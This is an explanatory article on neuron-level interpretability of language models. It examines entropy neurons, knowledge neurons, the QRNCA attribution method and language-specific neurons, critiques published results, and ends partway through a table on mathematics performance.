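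When the activation of neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M rises, the model's output moves towards the overall token frequencies and becomes less confident. The neuron's output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, so making them less likely brings the output closer to the true frequencies.

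A made-up vocabulary of three tokens, with frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, shows how this works. In both rows, the neuron subtracts half of v from the logits:

| Model's top token | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most common | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.81, 0.12, 0.07 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.15 → 0.04 |
| The rarest | 0.07, 0.03, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.23 | 1.77 → 2.47 |

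In the first row, the model overpredicts the common token, so suppressing that token makes the model less confident and brings its predictions closer to the frequencies. In the second row, suppressing common tokens makes the model more confident, because it lowers the probability of the common alternatives to a rare token.

Something like the second row may explain another of the study's results. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment on six token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M, using duplicated 100-token texts. Clipping neuron 23.417 during the second copy raised the entropy, so the neuron makes the model more confident in repeated text, the reverse of its usual effect. The neuron slightly lowered the loss on tokens that the model predicted well and raised it more on tokens that the model got wrong. When a model is copying, even a rare token can have a high probability, and suppressing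 common tokens would then sharpen the prediction. Stolfo and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the reversal shows that the neuron does not always lower confidence.

*Distributed Specialization* (2025) later studied which neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia and GPT-2 matter for rare tokens. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), these neurons act in a coordinated way but are scattered through the network instead of forming a separate module.

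### Confidence beyond entropy neurons

If entropy neurons controlled confidence in general, we would expect them to change when training changes a model's confidence. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant, and the assistant is often overconfident compared with the base model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the entropy neurons of base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each version, they took the quarter of final-layer neurons with the largest output weights and picked the ten with the lowest logit variance.

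In each of five comparisons, the base and post-trained models shared eight to ten of these ten neurons. The ratio of weight size to the logarithm of logit variance changed by about 2% in Llama 2 and by less than 1% in the other models. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because they compared only output weights. Post-training could change the model's confidence without changing a neuron's output weights, by changing earlier layers so that the neuron is active more or less often. Their selection method may also suit Llama 3 poorly. The neurons that Tighidet and colleagues selected in Llama-3-8B had small output weights, and the method's first step would exclude many neurons like them. The results show that post-training largely preserves the neurons that the method selects. Ablating the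 same neurons before and after post-training would show whether it also preserves their effect.

Other signals of confidence arise much earlier than the last layer. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies "value neurons", whose activity before a model begins its answer helps predict whether the answer will be right. On mathematics and science questions in four models, their activity predicted correctness better on average than the model's token probabilities or stated confidence, though this result is only a correlation.

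Changing a model's internal activations can change the confidence it states in words. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in answers to trivia questions. Changing the residual stream at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Changes at the colon just before the rating had the most effect in layers 30 to 35. When they replaced the vector at the line break with one from a question the model had been unsure about, the rating fell, although the question and answer were the same. Experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model, also supported the view that models form this judgement before they need to report it.

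Entropy neurons in the last layer cannot be the source of that judgement. Their output at one token affects only the prediction of the next token, because no later attention layer can carry it further. When the model produces its rating, these neurons could make the probabilities of "likely" and "almost certain" more or less even, but the information about whether the answer is right has to come from earlier layers.

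## How are the neurons behind a particular answer found?

Researchers estimate how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the correct answer, then discard the neurons that also contribute to many other answers. The main method of this kind for large models, QRNCA, finds about 13 to 15 neurons per question on average. Changing these neurons affects the model's answer to that question more than its answers to questions from other fields. However, QRNCA works on multiple-choice questions, so it measures the probability of an option letter, not of the answer's own words.

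### Knowledge neurons in BERT

QRNCA adapts a score that Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, developed for BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. BERT-base has 12 ungated MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each. Dai and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and read each neuron's activation after the GeLU function, at the position of the blank. They then measured how the probability of "Dublin" changes as the activation grows from zero to its actual value:

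score_i = n̄_i ∫₀¹ P′(α n̄_i) dα

Here n̄_i is the neuron's actual activation, P(a) is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is a, and P′ is the gradient of P. This technique is called integrated gradients. In practice, Dai and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 evenly spaced steps and multiplied the average by n̄_i.

Averaging over steps matters when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" is 0.10 with the neuron at zero, 0.60 at half its actual value and 0.62 at its full value. If the probability rises in a straight line over the second half, activation times gradient is only 0.04, but the integral is 0.52. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a similar contrast in real models. At ranking attention heads and MLP layers by importance on four arithmetic tasks, activation times gradient scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored between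 0.91 and 1.20.

For a single neuron, the exact integral equals the drop in the answer's probability if that neuron alone were set to zero. But computing it separately for every neuron in BERT would take more than six million runs for a fact with nine prompts. Dai and colleagues took 13.3 seconds per fact, so they must have scaled many neurons' activations together and computed all their gradients at once. In that case, each score only approximates the neuron's own effect, because it also reflects the scaling of the other neurons.

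Some high-scoring neurons may respond to a prompt's wording or grammar, so Dai and colleagues used several prompts for each fact. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score, then kept only those shared by most of the prompts. They adjusted the required share of prompts until the average was between two and five neurons per fact, so the resulting average of 4.13 mostly reflects this setting.

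Dai and colleagues call the selected neurons knowledge neurons and found them mostly in the last few layers. Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When they selected neurons by activation alone, zeroing lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling lowered it by 1.3%.

Different facts can share knowledge neurons. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 of their roughly four neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared 0.09. The neurons also seem to respond to the relation in new text. The two neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence stating that fact, but 1.27 on one describing Dublin as an iconic destination.

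Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts BERT had learned. For each fact, they took about four knowledge neurons, subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output weights and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons.

### Longer answers and newer models

Dai and colleagues used only answers that fit in one blank. Many answers take several tokens, and Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, give the usual extension, which adds up the log probabilities of the tokens:

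log P(answer) = Σ_j log p(token j | question, earlier answer tokens)

This takes a lot of computation because it requires gradients for every token in the answer. It also scores one exact wording, although a model could word a long answer correctly in many ways.

The original method's formula needs only a probability and a neuron to scale, and Dai and colleagues expected it to extend easily to other models. Chen and colleagues, however, also describe the method as limited to encoder models such as BERT, as opposed to decoder models such as Llama and Mistral, which predict the next token from the text before it. The obstacles to using it on a decoder model such as Llama-2-7B are more practical, since that model has almost ten times as many MLP neurons as BERT-base, and each neuron in its gated layers has two values that a method could scale.

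### How QRNCA selects neurons

Chen and colleagues designed QRNCA (Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution) to avoid these problems. They turn each question into a multiple-choice question with four options and tell the model to reply with only a letter. For example, one geography question asks what to call the tendency for migration to decrease with distance, and the options are push factors, migration selectivity, distance decay and pull factors. The correct answer is distance decay, the third option, so the method needs the probability of only one token, "C", however long the answer is.

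A neuron that simply promotes the letter C would score well on this question even if it had no connection with migration. Chen and colleagues therefore use three differently worded prompts and shuffle the options, so that the correct letter varies. They then compute an attribution score for each neuron:

a_i = (1/Z) Σ_q (ū_i/16) Σ_k P_q′(k ū_i/16)

Here ū_i is the neuron's actual up-projection, and P_q(u) is the probability of the correct letter under prompt q when the up-projection is u. The inner sum covers the 16 steps k = 1 to 16, and the outer sum the three prompts. Z is the sum of all the neurons' scores before division, so dividing by it puts different questions on the same scale.

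The up-projection gave Chen and colleagues better results than the gate output. This is puzzling because the two are multiplied together, so scaling either one should have the same effect. Perhaps they scaled the gate's input, before the SiLU function, in the comparison.

For each question, the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score form a cluster. Many neurons recur in the clusters for unrelated questions. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports similar repetition with the method of Dai and colleagues, and argues that the recurring neurons route information instead of storing facts. QRNCA gives such neurons a lower weight, called inverse cluster attribution:

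weight_i = ln(N / (c_i + 1))

N is the number of questions, and c_i is the number of clusters that contain the neuron. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) compares this step to TF-IDF, a formula from text search that gives less weight to words found in many documents.

The final score is the attribution score times this weight. QRNCA takes up to 20 neurons with the highest final scores in the question's cluster, then removes any that appear in more than 30% of all clusters, which Chen and colleagues call common neurons. Here is how this would work for four invented neurons in one question's cluster, out of a set of 100 questions:

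| Neuron | Attribution score | Clusters containing it | Weight | Final score | Removed as common? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.060 | no |
| B | 0.050 | 49 | 0.69 | 0.035 | yes |
| C | 0.050 | 29 | 1.20 | 0.060 | no |
| D | 0.012 | 1 | 3.91 | 0.047 | no |

Neuron B contributes more to this answer than neuron A, but its final score is lower, and it is too common to keep anyway. Neuron C appears for 29 questions and still ties with neuron A, so a query-relevant neuron doesn't have to be unique to its question.

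As with LAPE, the result depends on what the comparison includes. Suppose a neuron appears in the clusters for 100 biology questions and no others. In a set of 552 questions on several subjects, it would be in 18% of the clusters and could count as query-relevant. If the set contained only those 100 biology questions, the neuron would be in every cluster, and QRNCA would remove it.

### Testing the neurons in Llama 2

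Chen and colleagues tested QRNCA on the instruction-trained version of Llama-2-7B with 1,152 questions. High-school exams in biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography supplied 552 of them. The other 600 covered facts such as birthplaces and employers, with 100 questions each in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Japanese and Russian. QRNCA found an average of 12.9 neurons per exam question and 15.2 per question in the multilingual set, and took about two minutes per question.

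For each question, the researchers doubled or zeroed the up-projections of the neurons found for it and measured the percentage change in the probability of the correct letter. They then made the same change while the model answered random questions from unrelated fields. The probability change ratio is the average change on the questions the neurons were found for divided by the average change on the unrelated ones, ignoring signs. A ratio of 1 means the neurons affect both sets of questions equally.

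Each cell below gives the change on the neurons' own questions, then the change on unrelated questions, with the published ratio in brackets. The knowledge neurons come from the method of Dai and colleagues, adapted to multiple choice:

| Neurons | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | both near 0% (1.0) | both near 0% (0.55) | both near 0% (2.0) | both near 0% (1.0) |
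| Highest activation | +93%, +92% (1.0) | −45%, −45% (1.0) | +44%, +40% (1.1) | −31%, −29% (1.1) |
| Knowledge neurons | +932%, +922% (1.0) | −86%, −85% (1.0) | +1,081%, +162% (6.7) | −87%, −48% (1.8) |
| QRNCA without inverse cluster attribution | +2,404%, +983% (2.5) | −83%, −74% (1.1) | +1,225%, +190% (6.5) | −82%, −37% (2.2) |
| QRNCA with common neurons | +919%, +328% (2.8) | −59%, −34% (1.8) | +607%, +55% (10.4) | −71%, −8% (8.5) |
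| QRNCA | +77%, +18% (4.4) | −28%, −5% (5.6) | +249%, +7% (41.2) | −56%, +2% (36.0) |

QRNCA has the highest ratios throughout, but the neurons it finds affect their own questions much less than those found by the other attribution methods. Its filters remove many influential neurons, and the ratio improves because the effect on unrelated questions falls proportionally more. QRNCA therefore finds neurons that contribute more specifically to an answer, which are not necessarily the ones that contribute most.

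The ratios for languages are less precise than they look. The published changes for doubling are 248.64% and 6.91%, which give a ratio of 36.0, not the reported 41.2, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. A ratio is also unstable when its denominator is close to zero. In one test, for example, random neurons get a ratio of 2.0 because 0.08% is twice 0.04%.

The averages for doubling can also mislead, because they must depend heavily on questions where the model initially gave the correct letter a low probability. A rise of 932% multiplies a probability by more than ten, which is impossible if it starts above 10%.

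Because the control questions come from unrelated fields, the comparison also does not show how specific the neurons are to a question. A neuron that helps with every biology question could have a high ratio. For the language questions, the controls are presumably in other languages, so a neuron that helps the model process French in general could look specific to one French question. Testing each question's neurons on other questions in the same subject or language would distinguish question-specific neurons from these more general ones.

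### Changing the chosen answer

A change in probability doesn't always change which option the model chooses. Chen and colleagues therefore counted how often doubling or zeroing the neurons turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse:

| Questions and change | Random | Highest activation | Knowledge neurons | QRNCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects, doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 12.6% |
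| Subjects, zeroed | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3.8% | 18.2% |
| Languages, doubled | 0.2% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 16.6% |
| Languages, zeroed | 0.3% | 0.3% | 16.0% | 24.8% |

On subject questions, zeroing knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct letter by 86% on average but changed only 3.8% of answers. Zeroing the neurons found by QRNCA lowered that probability by 28% but changed 18.2% of answers. Knowledge neurons probably raise the probabilities of all four letters together, so zeroing them lowers all four and mostly preserves their ranking.

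QRNCA's neurons may have some of the same problem. Li and colleagues report that boosting them raised the probability of the correct option by 138.9%, but also raised that of the wrong options by 106.2%, so the correct option became only about 16% more likely relative to the wrong ones. This can happen because the attribution score uses the correct letter's probability out of the whole vocabulary, so a neuron can score highly just by making the model more likely to reply with a letter.

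Li and colleagues propose measuring the correct letter's probability against the other three letters only:

P(correct) = exp(z_correct) / Σ_options exp(z_option)

A neuron that raises the logits of all four answer options equally gets no credit. The method also searches for "bad neurons", which have the most negative scores and so lower the correct option's probability. It combines neurons across several questions to find those that matter for a whole task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence.

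Li and colleagues compared their method with a version of QRNCA that they had adapted to whole tasks, changing 100 neurons in each case. On commonsense questions in Llama-2-7B, the new method halved accuracy, while zeroing QRNCA's neurons did not lower it. On sentiment, the new method lowered accuracy by 67% and QRNCA by 60%. The comparison favours the new method, because Li and colleagues tried different mixtures of good and bad neurons and reported the best result, while QRNCA had only good neurons to use. It also doesn't test QRNCA's original purpose of finding neurons for a single question.

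### Predicting the answer from a subject's neurons

Chen and colleagues also tested whether they could use a subject's neurons to predict the right answers to new questions. They pooled the query-relevant neurons for each subject and computed the gradient of each option letter's probability, which measures how strongly it responds to small changes in those neurons. They then chose the option with the largest total gradient. This was as accurate as the model's own answers for biology (0.96) and geography (0.89), and slightly less accurate for chemistry (0.67, compared with 0.71). Random guessing would score 0.25.

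These results are weaker evidence about the neurons than they may seem. Each subject had only about 20 questions, so the gap in chemistry is a single question. Chen and colleagues also replaced the wrong options with options from other subjects, so recognising which option belonged to biology could be enough to answer a biology question. They describe the prediction as using only the neurons' activity, but the gradients also depend on all the later layers. Repeating the test with random neurons would show how much of the accuracy comes from the selected ones.

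### Where the neurons lie and what they write

The query-relevant neurons lie mainly in layers 15 to 18 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, with another group around layer 30. Chen and colleagues mapped the neurons by their scores and saw clusters for the school subjects in layers 10 to 15, which they interpret as localised regions of knowledge. Different subjects still share many neurons, with an overlap between pairs of subjects that ranges from 0.35 to 0.49 and is highest for biology and geography. The overlap between languages is only 0.02 to 0.13. Chinese and Japanese have one of the highest, at 0.12, though French and Russian overlap slightly more.

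Common neurons lie mostly in the last layers, and many have output weights that are easy to interpret. Chen and colleagues multiplied these weights by the unembedding matrix and listed the tokens each neuron promotes most. One neuron promotes words such as "in", "and" and "to", another promotes the names of months, and a third promotes punctuation marks. Two others promote versions of the letters B and C, as expected when every answer is an option letter.

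Removing common neurons makes the remaining set more specific, but Chen and colleagues still found some neurons that promote letter tokens among the query-relevant neurons in the last layers. The query-relevant neurons in the middle layers promote tokens with no obvious connection to the question, such as "archivi" and "totalité". These neurons may affect the answer by changing what later layers do, in which case the tokens they promote directly would reveal little about their role.

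### Query neurons and value neurons

A neuron can contribute to an answer by promoting the answer's tokens or by activating other neurons that do. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) call the first kind "value neurons" and the second "query neurons." A query-relevant neuron can be either kind. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* uses "value neurons" differently, for neurons that help predict whether an answer will be right.

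To find value neurons, Yu and Ananiadou apply the unembedding before and after adding a neuron's output to the residual stream:

importance = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h)

Here w is the answer token, h is the residual stream just before the MLP layer adds its output, and v is the neuron's activation (in a gated layer, the product of the gate and the value it gates) times its output weights. The method needs no gradients, but it does not account for what later layers do with v.

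Using log probability helps the method find neurons in earlier layers, where the answer's probability is still small. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.002 gives an importance of 0.69, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 gives only 0.02. In the original Llama-7B, this score selected neurons in layers 17 to 31, while using the plain increase in probability selected only neurons in layers 23 to 31.

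Yu and Ananiadou tested the score on six kinds of answer, including capitals, colours and months, using sentences where the model already ranked the correct token highly. Zeroing the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons for each sentence lowered the average probability of the correct token from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B, and from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 Large. The drop was larger than with any of seven simpler scores, but they did not compare their score with gradient-based methods. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) extends the score to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP networks in a layer.

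To find query neurons, Yu and Ananiadou multiply a neuron's output vector by the input weights of a value neuron. A large positive result means the first neuron's output helps activate the second. They also divide attention heads into units they call attention neurons, which they score the same way.

This suggests that MLP neurons in the early and middle layers help activate attention neurons in later layers, which then help activate the MLP neurons that promote the answer. For a question about the capital of France, for example, early neurons might add information about France that a later attention head carries to the end of the prompt, where value neurons raise the probability of "Paris".

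Zeroing the top 1,000 query neurons for each sentence, in the early and middle MLP layers, reduced the correct token's probability by about 95% in both models. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons reduced it by about 1%. The query neurons matter for the prediction, but the comparison with random neurons cannot show whether they matter for the particular answer or for processing text in general.

The output weights of value neurons are usually easier to interpret than those of query neurons. One value neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes country names such as "Chile", "Finland" and "Ireland", while most query neurons promote tokens with no clear link to the answer. QRNCA's middle-layer neurons are similarly hard to interpret, so some of them may be query neurons. Unlike the value-neuron score, QRNCA uses gradients that pass through all the later layers, so it can detect neurons that affect the answer only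 by activating other neurons.

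## Do query-relevant neurons store the answer?

The evidence does not show that query-relevant neurons store answers. They affect the answers to the questions used to find them, but similar methods pick mostly different neurons when the same question is reworded. School subjects also don't seem to have dedicated neurons, at least by a measure that finds clear sets of neurons for languages.

The idea that a few neurons store each fact goes back to Dai and colleagues. Chen, Dejl and Toni, who developed QRNCA, conclude that Llama 2 stores knowledge mainly in its middle and top layers, and that the middle layers contain visible regions for school subjects. If a small set of neurons stores a fact, the same neurons should matter however the question is worded, and removing them should make the model lose the fact.

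### What QRNCA's own results leave open

Zeroing the neurons QRNCA identified for a school question changed whether the answer was right in only 18.2% of cases. Even that figure includes wrong answers that became right, which don't show that the model lost knowledge.

On the language questions, doubling the activations of QRNCA's neurons changed 16.6% of answers, only slightly more than the 14.3% for knowledge neurons. QRNCA's probability change ratio was much higher in the same test because its neurons had little effect on unrelated questions, not because they had a larger effect on the questions they were selected for.

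The multiple-choice format is another problem because the model only has to recognise "distance decay" among four options and reply with its letter, which may use different neurons than writing the phrase. Neurons that compare the question with the options could score highly without storing anything about migration. Chen, Dejl and Toni did not test whether the same neurons affect answers the model writes out in full. Their three prompts also change only the instructions, not the wording of the question.

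The regions for school subjects are partly an artifact of how the neurons are plotted, and only their concentration in certain layers is meaningful. One axis is the layer and the other is the neuron's index within its layer, which is arbitrary. An MLP layer sums its neurons' outputs, so reordering the neurons along with their weights would scatter any cluster along the index axis without changing the model.

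### The same fact in different words

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether a fact keeps its knowledge neurons when the wording changes. They are a different group from QRNCA's developers. They gave GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B several fill-in-the-blank prompts for each fact, found the neurons for each prompt, and computed a consistency score:

consistency = neurons found for at least two wordings / neurons found for any wording

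Suppose three wordings of a query lead to neurons A, B and C; A, D and E; and F, G and H. Only one of the eight neurons, A, appears more than once, so the score is 1/8. A fact counts as inconsistent if its score falls below a fixed threshold. In GPT-2, 42% of facts were inconsistent under all three attribution methods, compared with 55% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in Llama-3-8B. These percentages depend on the choice of threshold, but the scores themselves are low. In Llama-3-8B, they averaged 0.03 for inconsistent facts and only 0.16 to 0.19 for consistent ones.

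They then tried to erase facts by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where each score runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better:

| Facts | Neurons erased | Original wording erased | Other wordings erased | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | For one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | For one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
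| Consistent | For all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | For all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording of a query had almost no effect on answers to the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording worked better, but it doubled the model's perplexity and damaged many unrelated answers. Chen, Cao and colleagues conclude that these neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact.

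Noisy attribution could also produce low consistency, and agreement between the three methods does little to rule this out because all three are versions of integrated gradients. The erasure results are harder to explain as noise. If attribution had picked neurons at random, erasing them should have failed on the original wording too, but erasing the neurons for inconsistent facts worked about as well on that wording as erasing those for consistent facts.

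Attention seems to determine which of these neurons become active. When Chen, Cao and colleagues weakened the strongest attention scores for a prompt, the activations of that prompt's neurons fell sharply, while those of other neurons changed little.

### Neurons that serve many facts

Some of these neurons may encode a relation, such as "is the capital of", instead of a single fact. Dai and colleagues had found that facts with the same relation share more neurons. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for such neurons by selecting those whose activation patterns matched prompts about one relation. Switching off more of them damaged more facts, which suggests that the model spreads a relation over many neurons and uses different ones for different facts. Some neurons also mattered for two relations with little in common, and switching off one relation's neurons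 sometimes improved performance on another. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that such sharing is unavoidable, because models often store more facts than they have neurons.

*Darkness Visible* ran a small replication in GPT-2 Small, applying the method of Dai and colleagues to the last MLP layer and selecting the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were each selected for at least 16 of the prompts. Zeroing a prompt's 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas the probability should fall if those neurons store the answer. The neurons mostly promote common words such as "the", so removing them may leave more probability for the answer.

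That result is strange for neurons with high attribution scores, since a positive score should mean that a neuron helps the answer. The ranking may have ignored the sign. The study covers only the last layer of one small model, whereas most query-relevant neurons in Llama 2 lie in the middle layers. It accepts earlier evidence that MLP layers there do promote correct answers.

### Facts and grammar

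If attribution finds stored facts, its results for facts should look different from its results for other things. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by applying the same search to grammar in BERT, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the incorrect "Carl cures that horses".

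The search led to just two neurons. It selected the first for 93% of the noun pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and the second for every pair with "these" or "those". Zeroing the second neuron also lowered the probability of plural words that the search had not used, such as "both" and "several". Grammatical number could therefore be localised about as easily as a fact, and to the same upper layers.

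Zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, because the word occurs more often with plural nouns, even though phrases such as "scattered rioting" are correct. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. They also cite earlier tests on facts, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

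They also examined ROME, a method that changes a fact by rewriting the output weights of one MLP layer. ROME made GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This example is ambiguous because the edit had not changed the capital of Italy, so "Italy" was still a reasonable answer. In a more convincing example, an edit replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

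Niu and colleagues therefore say that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "knowledge". A model that reliably continues "toothache" with "dentist" has stored an association, but if the association does not extend to a synonym, it is narrower than the fact that dentists treat pain in teeth.

### Changing a fact somewhere else

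Researchers often take a successful edit as proof that they found where a model stores a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original output of a few neighbouring MLP layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

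tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

For a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.46, the tracing effect for those layers would be about 0.5.

They then used ROME to write a false answer into different layers. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

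ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

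These experiments concern layers, so they do not show that the same is true of single neurons, but they weaken one argument for knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues changed BERT's answer by rewriting a few neurons' output weights, but the edit may have overridden a fact stored elsewhere. Zeroing a neuron is better evidence because it shows that the model normally uses the neuron to produce the answer, although it does not show what the neuron contributes.

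### Facts shared between languages, and spare neurons

If neurons store facts independently of wording, some of them should work in more than one language. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for such neurons in two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT. They used attribution to find neurons shared by the same fact in different languages, including English and Chinese, and called them language-independent knowledge neurons. Most were in the last one or two layers.

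To test them, they suppressed and boosted the neurons and divided the effect on the fact by the effect on an unrelated fact, as QRNCA's developers later did. They then added the ratios for the two changes, so a score of 2 means that the neurons affect both facts equally:

| Neurons changed | English, m-BERT | English, m-GPT | Chinese, m-BERT | Chinese, m-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-independent | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
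| Found in the other language | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Both languages' neurons, in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

The language-independent neurons were clearly more specific to the fact than the alternatives in Chinese but barely specific in English, where changing both languages' neurons in turn worked better. The overlap between languages could also include neurons that influence many answers, which would explain the low English scores.

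The same paper describes degenerate knowledge neurons, which are pairs where suppressing either neuron alone hardly affects the answer but suppressing both makes it much less likely. Chen, Cao and colleagues found such pairs in single-language models too, and concluded that both neurons in a pair store the same fact. If so, ablating one neuron at a time would underestimate its importance.

However, two neurons can behave this way without either storing a full copy of the fact. Suppose only two answers are possible and each neuron adds 2 to the correct answer's lead in logits, for a total lead of 4. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.98. Removing one neuron lowers this by 0.10, to 0.88, and removing the other lowers it by a further 0.38, to 0.50, even though both neurons add the same amount to the lead.

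### School subjects compared with languages

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) asked whether school subjects have their own neurons. They studied three instruction-trained models with 939,008 MLP neurons in total. They sorted exam questions into four subject groups: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The languages they used for comparison were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

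They read each neuron's activation as the product of the gate output and the up-projection, ignored its sign, and averaged it over the tokens in each group of texts. A neuron's share for group d is then:

share_d = M_d / Σ_k M_k

Here M_d is the neuron's average activation on group d. A neuron that is equally active on all four groups has a 25% share for each. A 60% share for one group means the neuron is 4.5 times as active on that group as on the average of the other three.

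For the subjects, they recorded activations on the question alone. In a pilot study that included the answer options, the model's internal vectors had grouped questions by the letter the model was about to choose instead of by content. QRNCA's prompts include the options and ask for a letter, so a similar effect may influence the neurons it finds.

No neuron in any model had a share above 60% for a school subject, and for 99% of neurons the highest share was at most 38.8%. Yet a probe could identify a question's subject from the models' activations with over 85% accuracy. These results are compatible because a probe can combine slight differences across thousands of neurons. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the pattern of relations between neurons' activity reveals which of ten subjects a question belongs to.

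For languages and code, some neurons did pass 60%. Armstrong and colleagues then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for each group, leaving out the 0.1% most active overall, and compared the damage with that from a random set of the same size. The last two columns show the average change in NLL beyond the random set's effect:

| Model | MLP neurons | Share above 60% | On the neurons' own language or code | On the others |
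|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 250,880 | 1.14% | +1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 229,376 | 0.65% | +2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 458,752 | 0.84% | +3.37 | +0.006 |

A rise of 1.82 in NLL multiplies perplexity by about 6, and a rise of 3.37 by about 29. The largest effect was in Mistral-7B, where NLL rose by 8.58 on Chinese and only 0.013 on English. 2,293 neurons, 0.5% of the model's total, were enough to raise NLL on Chinese by 6.09. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers, as in other studies of recent models, while those for English and code were spread throughout the layers.

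Armstrong and colleagues also report ratios of up to 595 to 1 between the damage to a set's own domain and the damage to other domains. These ratios have the same weakness as QRNCA's, because their denominators are almost zero. The changes in NLL are better evidence, and they are large.

The sets have almost no overlap. No pair of language or code sets had a Jaccard similarity above 0.003, while two random sets containing 2% of neurons each would have a similarity of about 0.010. But this is weaker evidence, because a neuron's shares must add up to 100%. A high share for one language leaves little for the others, so low overlap is almost guaranteed.

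### Code neurons and mathematics

The sets for languages and code are less self-contained on other tasks. Armstrong and colleagues tested the masked models on 150 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in English. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with masking random neurons:

| Neurons masked | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
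|---|---|---|---|
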